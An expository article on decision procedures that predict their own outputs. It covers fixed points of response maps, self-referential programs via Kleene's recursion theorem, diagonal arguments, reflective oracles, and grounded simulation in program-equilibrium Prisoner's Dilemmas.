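# Decision procedures that predict their own outputs: fixed points and the regress of self-prediction

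## What it means for a procedure to predict its own output

A decision procedure is a program or rule that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. A chess engine is one, and so is the rule "take an umbrella if the sky is grey". The situation usually doesn't include the procedure itself, but sometimes it does. For example, a program that plans a week of deliveries on Monday has to allow for what it will choose on Thursday. Such a procedure can use a prediction of its own output before it has produced that output. Economists came to the problem of self-prediction in the 1950s, when they asked whether a published forecast could still come true after the public had read it. Philosophers came to it through the debate on determinism and free will, and researchers in artificial intelligence by trying to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

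The source code of a procedure is the text of its instructions. A procedure halts on an input if it returns something after finitely many steps, and some procedures never do. A self-prediction is a statement or probability that a procedure produces about its own output before giving that output. The source code and input of a deterministic procedure together fix its output. By the recursion theorem, a program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, so self-prediction does not fail for lack of information.

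A procedure may react to a prediction of its own output, which can make the prediction wrong. The procedure's response map is the function f that gives, for each prediction p it might hold about its output, the output that would follow. A prediction is correct exactly when f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f. Whether a fixed point exists depends only on the response map, but whether the procedure can find one depends on how it tries to compute it.

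### Four response maps

If the only outputs are 0 and 1, and the prediction is also a plain 0 or 1, there are four possible response maps.

| Response map | Output after predicting 0 | Output after predicting 1 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Negation | 1 | 0 | none |

Under the two constant maps, the prediction does not affect the output, as is usual in scientific prediction. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives the example of calculating Jupiter's orbit. The physical activity of calculating exerts some pull on the planet, but astronomers can safely ignore it.

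The other two maps are the test cases for every method in the following sections. The copying procedure outputs whatever it predicts it will output, and the contrary procedure outputs the opposite of its prediction.

The problem with the copying procedure is that it would be right whether it predicted 0 or 1, and nothing in its response map favours either prediction. The online post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives self-confidence as a rough human example. People who think they are competent work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent do not try.

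The contrary procedure cannot correctly predict its own output. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine a counterpredictive device and holds that it is not hard to show that one is physically possible. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a computer program need only return 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models both patterns in a population of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they try to avoid a traffic jam.

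The contrary procedure's behaviour can still be determined, and even known in advance. In the set-up of Rummens and Cuypers, a predictor has to print 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, and a second system reads the slip and then chooses 0 or 1. Write P for the printed digit and A for the later choice. The predictor has to make P = A, but the second system always chooses A = not-P, so the predictor would need P = not-P, which has no solution. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution, the second system will choose 1. Anyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor, but the predictor cannot print the correct answer, because printing 1 would make the second system choose 0.

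An outside observer whose forecast doesn't affect the system has no such difficulty. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws of nature and the starting conditions give two equations, which already fix P and A. Requiring a correct forecast adds a third equation. For an outside observer, this equation also introduces a third unknown, the observer's own forecast. If the predictor is inside the system, there are still only two unknowns, so the three equations may have no solution.

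In that arrangement, the predictor and the agent are separate systems. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, had already removed the slip of paper. His "contrapredictive" agent cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. It has the same data as the predictor, works out the prediction unaided and then acts against it. If the predictor and the agent are one program, that program is the contrary procedure. Scriven concluded that the data, if true, imply no prediction about the agent's choice. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the data imply with what a predictor inside the situation can derive without making the prediction false. Their reply looks right, because with the default of 0 in place, "the output will be 1" follows from the rules of the set-up.

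They are less convincing when they call the copying case exceptional and expect self-referential equations of the form P = f(P) to have no solution in general. Most response maps have a fixed point. With n possible outputs there are nⁿ maps, and (n−1)ⁿ of them have no fixed point, because in those maps each prediction must lead to one of the n−1 other outputs. That share is a quarter when n is 2 and rises towards 1/e, about 37 per cent, as n grows. Counting maps does not show how often each kind occurs in practice, but it does not support the idea that consistent self-predictions are rare.

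### Three problems that share the name "regress"

If a procedure predicts itself in the most obvious way, by running its own code, it never finishes. The copy it runs reaches the same instruction and starts another copy, which does the same. This happens whatever the procedure's response map is. For example, suppose a procedure first simulates itself to the end and then outputs 0 regardless of the result. Its response map is constant and its only correct self-prediction is 0, but it never outputs anything because the simulation never finishes.

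A self-refuting prediction is a different problem and involves no infinite regress. When the contrary procedure is given a prediction from outside, it outputs the opposite and halts. This looks like a regress only if somebody keeps correcting the prediction, from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Several writers in the 1960s and 1970s treated this exchange as a race that the faster calculator would win. Rummens and Cuypers rule out the race by requiring the prediction at a definite time before the action, so that the predicted system always has time to read it and react. Calculating faster does not help, because neither 0 nor 1 matches the output that the procedure gives in response.

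The name also covers the problem of deciding how to decide. Someone who is unsure which rule to choose by needs a rule for choosing among rules, and may be just as unsure about that one. Each level can be finite and free of contradiction, but that gives no reason to stop at any of them. The regress could end at a fixed point, which here would be a rule that recommends itself when applied to the choice among rules.

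### Predictions as probabilities

The contrary procedure has no fixed point as long as predictions and outputs are plain digits. Suppose instead that the procedure predicts the probability p that its output will be 1, then outputs 1 with probability f(p). The response map f now sends the interval [0,1] to itself, and its fixed points are where its graph meets the diagonal, the line f(p) = p.

If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. The difference g(p) = f(p) − p equals f(0) at p = 0, which cannot be negative, and f(1) − 1 at p = 1, which cannot be positive. Since g is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Leiden University's *Introduction to Algebraic Topology, Fall 2018, practice exercises* (2018) open with this short proof. With more than two outputs, a prediction is a list of probabilities,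 and a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911 still guarantees a fixed point for continuous f. *Fixed Point Discussion*, an online companion to a set of exercises, describes such results as topological and non-constructive, meaning that they guarantee that a fixed point exists without supplying a way to find it.

For a contrary procedure that randomises in this way, f(p) = 1 − p, so the fixed point is one half. If the procedure predicts one half, it tosses a fair coin, and its prediction is correct. Randomising makes the copying procedure's problem worse. Its map is f(p) = p, so every number in the interval is a fixed point, and the procedure must choose among infinitely many self-fulfilling predictions instead of two.

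The argument depends on continuity. Suppose a procedure outputs 1 for certain when p is below one half and 0 for certain when p is one half or more. Any prediction below one half is too low, and any prediction of one half or more is too high. The graph jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so it never meets the diagonal. The online essay *Fixed points and free will* describes a similar agent that picks option 1 if the stated probability of option 1 is 25 per cent or less, and option 0 otherwise.

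Every deterministic procedure that reacts to p has a jump somewhere, because a continuous map on the interval that takes only the values 0 and 1 must be constant. A jump does not always rule out a correct prediction. For example, a procedure that outputs 1 exactly when p is at least one half is right whether it predicts 0 or 1. The solution disappears when the output jumps down across the diagonal. One known repair, which allows a whole set of responses at the point of the jump, is covered in a later section with randomising oracles.

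Economists and philosophers have debated this same condition for elections. As Palacio-Vera recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani in 1954, and Simon in the same year, wrote the actual outcome as a function R(P) of the published prediction P and used Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. Simon's case was the effect of polls on votes. Scriven objected that voters' response may well jump at 50 per cent, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent with no poll published, but supporters worth five points desert if a poll shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50 per cent produces 47 and any other forecast produces 52, so no forecast is correct. If the deserters are worth only one point, a forecast of 51 comes true. Scriven's example doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that whether the theorem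 applies depends on how voters react. Palacio-Vera adds that even if R is continuous, the forecaster needs to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, to find P, and may never learn it.

*Fixed points and free will* defends the continuity assumption on physical grounds. The resistance of a real transistor varies smoothly with voltage, so a physical agent that reads in a probability should also respond smoothly. A commenter objected that a finite machine reads its input as a string of digits, and that continuous maps on strings need not have fixed points. The reply was that finite machines are themselves an idealisation, and that a smooth response with a little noise added still has an approximate fixed point. For decision procedures in the sense used here, the commenter has the stronger argument. A program that contains the test "is p below one half?" branches one way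 or the other however its transistors behave, so its response cannot be assumed to be continuous.

Even where the fixed point exists, it may be of little use. Another commenter noted that a predictor whose only correct answer is fifty-fifty guesses the action no better than a coin flip. The author answered that the prediction still has content, since an agent that chose "left" every time would soon refute it. Both are correct, because a probability of one half accurately describes the randomising contrary procedure but doesn't help anyone predict what it will do on a particular occasion.

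### Why an agent would need to predict itself

Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, so they don't address self-prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to playing a video game, where the player can learn everything about the game without having to model the player. An agent inside its environment isn't separate from it in this way, because its long-term plans depend on its own later actions and its beliefs affect the world. The survey gives the example of mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and, like the contrary procedure, act to make it wrong.

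The other reason a procedure may need to predict its own output is that it interacts with other agents. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second; any numbers with the same ranking would work.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
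|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but if both defect they get 1 each, and if both cooperate they get 2 each. If both players run the same deterministic source code on the same input, their moves must match, so they either both cooperate or both defect. A player that could predict its own move could therefore predict its opponent's. One could argue that such a player should cooperate because its decision settles both moves, or that it should defect because it controls only its own. *Embedded Agency* lists this "twin" version among the contentious problems of decision theory, and the answer depends on how much one counts as part of the agent.

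Two players with different code can still predict themselves indirectly, by predicting each other. Suppose each player cooperates exactly when it predicts that the other will. Row's move then depends on Column's, which depends on Row's, so Row's move depends on itself through the copying map, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If Column instead does the opposite of what it predicts Row will do, the map becomes negation, and no pair of definite moves is consistent. In both cases, if each player predicts by running the other's code, the result is the infinite loop that *Embedded Agency* describes, even though the first case has two consistent outcomes.

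## Why a program can contain its own description but cannot finish by running itself

A program can obtain its own source code quickly and use it safely, so self-reference alone does not prevent it from finishing. It never finishes if it tries to predict its own output by running that code on the same input it is already working on.

### How a program obtains its own text

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the relevant theorem in 1938, before there were any computers to run programs on. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, restates it for modern programming languages. Write p(q, d) for the output of a program p on the inputs q and d. A program is a piece of text, so it can itself be an input to another program. Kleene's second recursion theorem is that for every program p with two inputs there is a program p* with one input such that, for every d,

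p*(d) = p(p*, d).

So running p* on d gives the same result as running p on both d and the text of p*. The equation also holds when neither computation halts.

The proof needs a specialiser s. Given the text of a two-input program p and a value a, s returns the text of a one-input program that, on input d, computes p(a, d). The specialiser edits the text of p without running it, deleting the instruction that reads the first input and inserting one that sets this input to a.

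1. Write a program t that, on inputs q and d, computes s(q, q) and passes the result to p. That is, t(q, d) = p(s(q, q), d).
2. Let p* be the text s(t, t).
3. By the definition of s, p*(d) = t(t, d). By the definition of t, this equals p(s(t, t), d), which is p(p*, d).

To get a self-printing program, let p be the program that returns its first input and ignores the second. Then t(q, d) is s(q, q), and p* amounts to "set q to the text of t, then return s(q, q)". When p* runs, it computes s(t, t), which is its own text. *Oracles and Self-Reference*, a lecture from an MIT computer science course, explains the trick with an English instruction, reworded here: Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part.

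There is no regress here because p* contains a copy of t, which is shorter than p*, and builds the rest during the run. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* notes more generally that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, though it can contain a description from which it can simulate itself. The web page *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates this with a robot whose transparent front lets it read its own program in a mirror and copy it onto a board. Since the copy is outside the robot, it doesn't have to include a further copy.

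The construction also takes little computation. Jones points out that Kleene's proof never uses a universal program, one that can run any program from its text. In a small language without loops or tests, the construction takes a constant number of steps. The resulting program can use its text and then halt, so self-reference alone does not keep a program from finishing. One of Jones's examples returns 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) also gives a version for two programs in which each has the text of both, so the two players of a Prisoner's Dilemma could each start with the other's source code.

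### Running the two test procedures

Kleene's theorem makes it easy to write both test procedures as programs that predict by direct simulation. The copying procedure obtains its own text, runs it on the current input and returns the result. The contrary procedure does the same but returns the opposite.

Fenner sets close relatives of both procedures as exercises. The contrary one, which simulates itself on the same input and returns the opposite answer, is easier to analyse. If it returned 1, the simulated run must have returned 0. But the simulated run uses the same program and input, so it must also have returned 1. The same contradiction follows if the procedure returned 0, so it never halts.

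That argument doesn't work for the copying procedure, because 0 and 1 are both consistent outputs. Fenner tells students to assume that the program comes from the construction in the proof. They need this assumption because "R does whatever R does" is true of every program R, so the requirement alone doesn't determine any behaviour. The constructed program loops because it can't return anything until its simulation does, and that simulation can't return anything until its own simulation does, and so on.

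Some programs that run themselves do finish. Jones discusses a program for the factorial function, n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1. It returns 1 on input 0. On any larger input, it runs its own text on n−1 and multiplies the result by n. Each nested run gets a smaller input, so the runs eventually reach 0 and stop. A procedure can't predict its present output this way, because it would have to run itself on the same input.

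Jones reports that even the factorial program took exponential time in an early implementation, because an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) interpreted itself n levels deep. If interpretation makes a program ten times slower, n levels make it 10ⁿ times slower. The implementers reduced the time to linear by adding a language feature that passed each nested call to the interpreter already running.

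### "Never halts" as a fixed point

Hartley Rogers proved a theorem closely related to Kleene's. For any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, there is a program R that behaves exactly like f(R). This holds even if f turns each program into one that runs the original and returns the opposite answer. R then behaves like its own opposite, which at first sight contradicts what was said earlier about the contrary procedure.

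Such a program exists because programs compute partial functions, which may have no value on some inputs. A program that never halts behaves the same as its opposite, because a program that waits for its answer in order to reverse it never halts either. So the possible results are 0, 1 and "never halts". The table extends the response maps to this third result. Its last two rows show two ways to write a procedure whose only possible output is 0.

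| Procedure | If the simulation never halts | If it returns 0 | If it returns 1 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | never halts | 0 | 1 | never halts, 0, 1 |
| Contrary | never halts | 1 | 0 | never halts |
| Simulates itself, then returns 0 | never halts | 0 | 0 | never halts, 0 |
| Returns 0 without simulating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By Kleene's first recursion theorem, a separate result, a recursive program computes the least fixed point of its definition, meaning the one that has a value only where the definition forces one. Applying the definition repeatedly, starting from the function with no values, produces this fixed point. For the factorial program, the first round gives 0! = 1, the second adds 1! = 1, the third adds 2! = 2, and so on. For the copying and contrary procedures, no round gives a value, because they need a value before they can return one.

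Direct simulation therefore has the same fixed point for both test procedures, but that fixed point is useless for making a decision because the procedure never acts. The copying procedure fails to act even though 0 and 1 were both available as consistent predictions.

### Counting the steps

Counting steps shows more directly why a program can't finish a run that includes a full simulation of itself, whatever it does with the result. Suppose the run takes T steps in all, including a step-by-step simulation of the whole run and at least one further step, such as returning the answer. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, so the whole run takes at least T + 1. No finite number is at least one more than itself, so the run can't be finite.

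*Diagonalizing Through the $\omega$-Chain* (2026) generalizes this result. If simulation requires extra resources, a machine with a fixed time limit can't simulate itself within that limit, and the same is true of circuits of fixed depth and of register machines. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to a computer simulating the universe that contains it. An exact simulation must include the computer, and the simulated computer must then simulate the universe and itself again. A computer whose internal state was decoupled from the universe would avoid this recursion.

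The argument rules out only one method of self-prediction, in which a program reproduces its own run. A program can print "I will output 1" and then output 1. The announcement is true and takes almost no computation. A program that counts to a billion and then returns 1, whatever happened during the count, could learn what it will return from a short check of its own text before it starts counting. The copying procedure could likewise adopt the prediction 1 and make it true by outputting 1.

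### Why no program predicts every program

A program that does the opposite of what is predicted is a problem for every prediction method, including those that avoid simulation. Let H be any program that always halts and, given the text of a program and an input, predicts whether that program will output 1 on that input. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program B that obtains its own text, runs H on that text and B's input, and outputs 0 if H predicts 1 and 1 otherwise. Since H always halts, B does too, and H's prediction about B is wrong. *Oracles and Self-Reference* presents this diagonal argument as a formal version of the paradoxes of free will.

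An outside observer can still find out what B outputs by running it, and another program could store the answer in advance. Every predictor gets at least one program wrong, but it doesn't follow that they all get the same one wrong. The argument also assumes that H always answers. A predictor that sometimes fails to halt could be right whenever it does answer.

A halting oracle is an imagined device that reports whether any given ordinary program halts on a given input, which no program can compute in general. It would correctly report that the contrary procedure that simulates itself never halts. But a decision procedure that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers don't cover it.

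An oracle can't decide halting for all the machines that use it either, because a machine could query the oracle about whether it will itself halt and then do the opposite. A stronger oracle can decide halting for every machine that uses the first one, but not for all those that use the stronger oracle itself. *Oracles and Self-Reference* derives an infinite hierarchy of unsolvable problems by repeating this argument.

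Game theorists meet the same difficulty when they try to define perfect rationality. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who imagines players modelled as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, exchanging descriptions of themselves before play. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents perfectly, since it has every detail of their design. Binmore says that a universal machine can do this, but not while also taking part in the game. He concludes that perfect rationality is unattainable in this sense.

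Two machines that each predict by running the other would loop for ever, as Fallenstein and colleagues note. This does not happen in every game. If the opponent plays a fixed move, a machine can run the opponent's code to find its move and then reply to it. The difficulty arises when each machine's move depends on a prediction of the other's, as in Matching Pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by differing.

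### Whether predictor and predicted can both finish

David Lewis and Jane Richardson raised a question about computing time in their reply to Scriven. Scriven's contrapredictive agent works out the prediction for itself and then does something else. Scriven says that such an agent is simple to program and easy to supply with the same information as the predictor. Kleene's theorem supports the second claim, since a program can have its own text and the predictor's. But Scriven also stipulates that the agent has the means to finish the calculation before it must choose.

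In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson accept that Scriven may give the agent, whom they call the avoider, any abilities he likes. But they add that the predictor must have enough computing time, because otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. Scriven's argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that some pair of time allowances lets both the predictor and the avoider finish, each given the time the other has. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

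Counting steps shows that a predictor and an avoider cannot both finish if each has to simulate the other. Suppose the predictor needs P steps and the avoider needs A. The predictor has to follow the avoider's whole calculation, so P must be greater than A. The avoider has to repeat the predictor's whole calculation and then act, so A must also be greater than P.

Lewis and Richardson trace the premise's appeal to an ambiguity. For any given avoider, some predictor has enough time to finish, and for any given predictor, some avoider does. Someone who hears that "both can in principle do enough" may take it to mean that both can finish against each other, which doesn't follow. Lewis and Richardson accept that Scriven's argument shows, as the diagonal argument does, that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, but they reject his stronger claim that a single avoider could defeat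 all predictors.

Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no time limit, who puts off choosing until he has either duplicated the prediction or learned that it cannot be finished. Such an avoider would be unpredictable, but if he can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. This is the infinite loop of two programs that simulate each other, described 50 years before *Reflective Oracles*. Lewis and Richardson refuse to count such endless calculation as possible even in principle.

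For two separate deterministic programs, Lewis and Richardson have the stronger argument. If both finished, the predictor would have reasoned correctly from true data to a false conclusion, so they can't both finish. This answer doesn't work for a procedure that predicts itself. A slow avoider can run out of time before it has duplicated the prediction, but the contrary procedure makes the prediction itself and needs only one more step to reverse it. If it completes the prediction at all, it has time to falsify it. The same is true when the predictor hands over its prediction on a slip of paper, as in Rummens and Cuypers's set-up.

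### Lawvere's theorem and the ways out

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere found a theorem that covers the diagonal argument and many others like it. The theorem is easiest to see in a table. Suppose there are just three programs, A, B and C, each of which takes a program's text as input and returns 0 or 1.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Program B** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
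| **Program C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, where each program receives its own text, is 0, 1, 1. Reversing each digit gives 1, 0, 0. This can't be any program's row, because it differs from A's row in the first place, from B's in the second and from C's in the third.

Lawvere's theorem replaces 0 and 1 with any set of answers, and the reversal with any function f from answers to answers. Suppose the table is complete, meaning that every way of assigning answers to the inputs appears as some row. Applying f to each entry on the diagonal must then give a row of the table, say the row of program D. D's answer on any input x is f applied to x's answer on x. When x is D itself, D's answer on D is f applied to that same answer, so the answer is a fixed point of f. Every f therefore has a fixed point if the table is complete, which means the table can't be complete if some f has none.

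Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses this argument to set limits on a physical system that measures itself. He assumes that measurement disturbs the system and changes every possible outcome into a different one. The conclusion needs this assumption because a disturbance that left even one outcome unchanged would have a fixed point. Svozil also stresses that the limit is compatible with Kleene's theorem, so a system can contain a complete description of itself and still be unable to predict everything it will do.

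The function f for the contrary procedure has no fixed point among the answers 0 and 1, so neither answer can correctly predict its output. A method of self-prediction therefore cannot both allow every computable reaction to a prediction and always return a true 0 or 1.

One option is to accept partial answers. If a blank counts as an answer, reversal has a fixed point, because the reverse of a blank is a blank. Ordinary programming languages allow blanks in this sense, and direct simulation of the test procedures shows the drawback. A method that allows blanks can still do better than direct simulation if it finds answers where no contradiction arises, as with the copying procedure.

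A procedure can also test whether a statement is provable instead of whether it is true. Fenner describes a program that searches through all the proofs in a formal system and halts if it finds a proof that it never halts. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, because finding one would make the program halt and the proved statement false. The program therefore never halts, but the system can't prove this. Some true predictions are thus unprovable in the system, though this involves no contradiction. A decision procedure can deliberately include a similar rule that makes it act contrary to any proof it finds about its own action.

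If the answers are probabilities, reversal maps p to 1 − p and has a fixed point at one half. *Reflective Oracles* uses this approach, with an oracle that may answer at random in borderline cases. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous f, but whether a complete table of such answers exists is a separate and harder question.

The last option is to approximate. Consider a procedure that runs once a day and estimates the probability that it will output 1 as the share of earlier days on which it did so, starting with an estimate of 0. It outputs 1 if the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. No estimate is a correct probability for that day's output because, as explained earlier, the response map jumps down across the diagonal. But the outputs run 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the estimate approaches one half, which is the long-run share of days on which the procedure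 outputs 1.

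## Ending the simulation by a depth limit or a random stop

A procedure that predicts itself by direct simulation never finishes, because each copy starts another copy in the same situation. A counter on each run can prevent this. A run with its counter at k > 0 starts a copy with the counter at k − 1 and responds to the copy's output. When the counter is at 0, the run simulates nothing and returns a preset base action b. A run that starts at k therefore ends after k nested simulations.

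### A fixed depth limit

With a depth limit, the copying procedure always returns b, because the innermost run returns b and each outer run copies the result of the run inside it. Every run that makes a prediction therefore predicts its own output correctly.

The contrary procedure reverses the answer at each level. With b = 1, the results are as follows.

| Depth limit | Prediction | Output |
|---|---|---|
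| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction is wrong at every depth, so raising the limit doesn't help. The outputs don't converge either, because even limits give 1 and odd limits give 0.

A depth limit works when repeated responses to b settle on one value. A procedure that outputs 0 whatever it predicts will predict correctly from depth 2 onwards, even if b is 1. With more than two outputs, success can depend on the base action. Suppose a procedure responds to 0 with 1, to 1 with 0 and to 2 with 2. The prediction 2 is a fixed point, and the procedure finds it if b is 2. If b is 0 or 1, the outputs alternate between 0 and 1 however deep the simulation goes.

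With a depth limit, a run simulates only runs with a lower counter, never itself, so the step-counting argument does not apply. A run with a lower counter is a slightly different computation and may have a different output.

### A random stop

Grounded simulation stops at random instead of using a counter. Each run returns b with a small probability e, and otherwise runs the same program once and responds to the result. Oesterheld (2018) used this method in *Robust program equilibrium* for programs that play games against each other, but it also works for a single procedure that predicts itself.

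The simulated run is now the same program with the same chance of stopping, so if it draws fresh random numbers, it has the same probability p of returning 1 as the run that started it. There are two ways for a run to return 1. It can stop at once, with probability e, and return 1 if b is 1. Or it can simulate, with probability 1 − e, and return 1 in response to what it sees. Write r(p) for the chance that it returns 1 after responding to a simulated output that is 1 with probability p. Then

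p = e·b + (1 − e)·r(p).

For the copying procedure, r(p) = p. The equation becomes p = e·b + (1 − e)·p, which simplifies to e·p = e·b, so p = b.

For the contrary procedure, r(p) = 1 − p. With b = 1, the equation is p = e + (1 − e)(1 − p) = 1 − (1 − e)·p, so

p = 1/(2 − e).

At e = 0.1 this is 0.526. With b = 0, the answer is (1 − e)/(2 − e), or 0.474 at e = 0.1. As e approaches 0, both answers approach one half, the value that reflective oracles assign to the contrary procedure.

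Counting reversals gives the same result. The chance that exactly k simulations run before the random stop is e(1 − e)ᵏ. With b = 1, the contrary procedure outputs 1 exactly when k is even, so the probability that it outputs 1 is the sum of the terms for even k, e/(1 − (1 − e)²) = 1/(2 − e).

Some procedures that respond to a stated probability have no fixed point, such as the one that outputs 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. Grounded simulation avoids this problem because the procedure receives a single digit instead of p. The digit is 1 with probability p, so r(p) is the average of the procedure's responses to 0 and to 1, weighted by 1 − p and p. The graph of r is therefore a straight line with no jumps. A procedure that has to respond to p itself would need many simulations to estimate it, and even two simulations per run can keep the process from ending.

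### Why there is only one solution

A function F is a contraction if there is some number c below 1 such that, for all p and q, the distance between F(p) and F(q) is at most c times the distance between p and q. The contraction theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, states that a contraction of the interval [0,1] into itself has exactly one fixed point. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it also gives a way to find the fixed point, since applying F repeatedly from any starting point in the interval produces values that converge to it.

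A contraction F cannot have two fixed points, because applying F would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. Applying F repeatedly converges because each step is at most c times as long as the one before, where c < 1.

For grounded simulation, F(p) = e·b + (1 − e)·r(p). The line r runs between two values in [0,1], so its slope is between −1 and 1, and F is a contraction with c = 1 − e. At e = 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so 44 steps from any starting point are enough to come within 0.01 of the solution.

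The random stop makes the biggest difference to the copying procedure. Its equation without the stop is p = p, so every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. Adding the stop leaves p = b as the only solution, however small e is. Even if e is one in a million, the procedure outputs 1 every time it halts when b = 1, and 0 when b = 0. The programmer therefore determines the output by choosing b, and the contraction theorem gives no reason to prefer either value.

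### The cost of a rare stop

Let N be the average number of runs, counting the original. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − e it starts another, which leads to N runs on average, counting itself. So N = 1 + (1 − e)·N, which gives N = 1/e. At e = 0.1, the process takes ten runs on average and more than fifty about one time in 200.

| e | Contrary procedure, b = 1 | Contrary procedure, b = 0 | Average runs |
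|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 100 |

Ten runs may still take a long time if each level of simulation is ten times slower than the one outside it, as in the earlier example of nested interpreters. Level n then takes 10ⁿ units of time, and the process reaches it with probability 0.9ⁿ, so it adds 9ⁿ to the average time. The average is therefore infinite, even though the procedure halts with probability 1. The remedy used for the factorial program works here too.

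In an interview with Oesterheld, Daniel Filan complained that the nested runs were wasteful (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a program that recognises the pattern could draw the number of levels at random from the right distribution, then apply the response that many times to the base action without doing any of the nested runs. For the copying procedure even this is unnecessary, because copying b any number of times gives b.

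A procedure that needs two simulations per run has a more serious problem. Let q be the probability that the process ever ends. It ends if the first run stops at once, or if the first run simulates and both simulations end, so

q = e + (1 − e)·q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = e/(1 − e). We can tell which applies from the chance that the process ends within a given number of levels. At e = 0.1, the chance of ending with no simulation at all is 0.1. The chance of ending within one level is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109, and within two levels it is about 0.1107. These chances keep rising but never pass 1/9, because the equation gives each one from the one before, and a value of at most 1/9 always gives another of at most 1/9. So the process ends with probability 1/9 and runs forever with probability 8/9.

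Each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so simulations multiply faster than they stop. The process is certain to end only if e is at least one half, and then at least half of all runs return the base action without predicting anything.

### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld designed grounded simulation for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennenholtz studied in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code and outputs the player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise, so an extra space in one of two copies makes both defect.

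Oesterheld's program, the grounded Fair Bot, cooperates with probability e. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such bots meet, they simulate each other in nested runs until one run cooperates without starting another simulation, and every run outside it copies that move. This is the copying procedure split between two programs, with cooperation as the base action. Oesterheld compares it to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

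The bots also give each other a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability x against the grounded bot. The bot then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x. In this game a player gains 3 whenever the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent's average payoff is

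1 + 3(e + (1 − e)x) − x = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)x.

This rises with x as long as e is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply. When e is above 2/3, the bot cooperates so often without simulating its opponent that defection gives a higher payoff. The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 1/2 for those used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3.

The grounded bot responds to what the opponent does, so how the opponent's code is written doesn't matter. The 2022 note shows that the bot even cooperates with programs that cooperate only after finding a formal proof about their opponent.

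It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would score 4 instead of 3. One simulation shows what the opponent does, but not whether it would do the same against a defector. When Filan raised this, Oesterheld was not sure that it was a flaw. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator would be a mistake if a sophisticated player were choosing at random between that program and others that first check how their opponent treats it. That defence requires an unusually elaborate opponent, and Oesterheld said that in an actual tournament he would mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators, since many entrants submit programs that don't work as intended.

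### More players and shared random numbers

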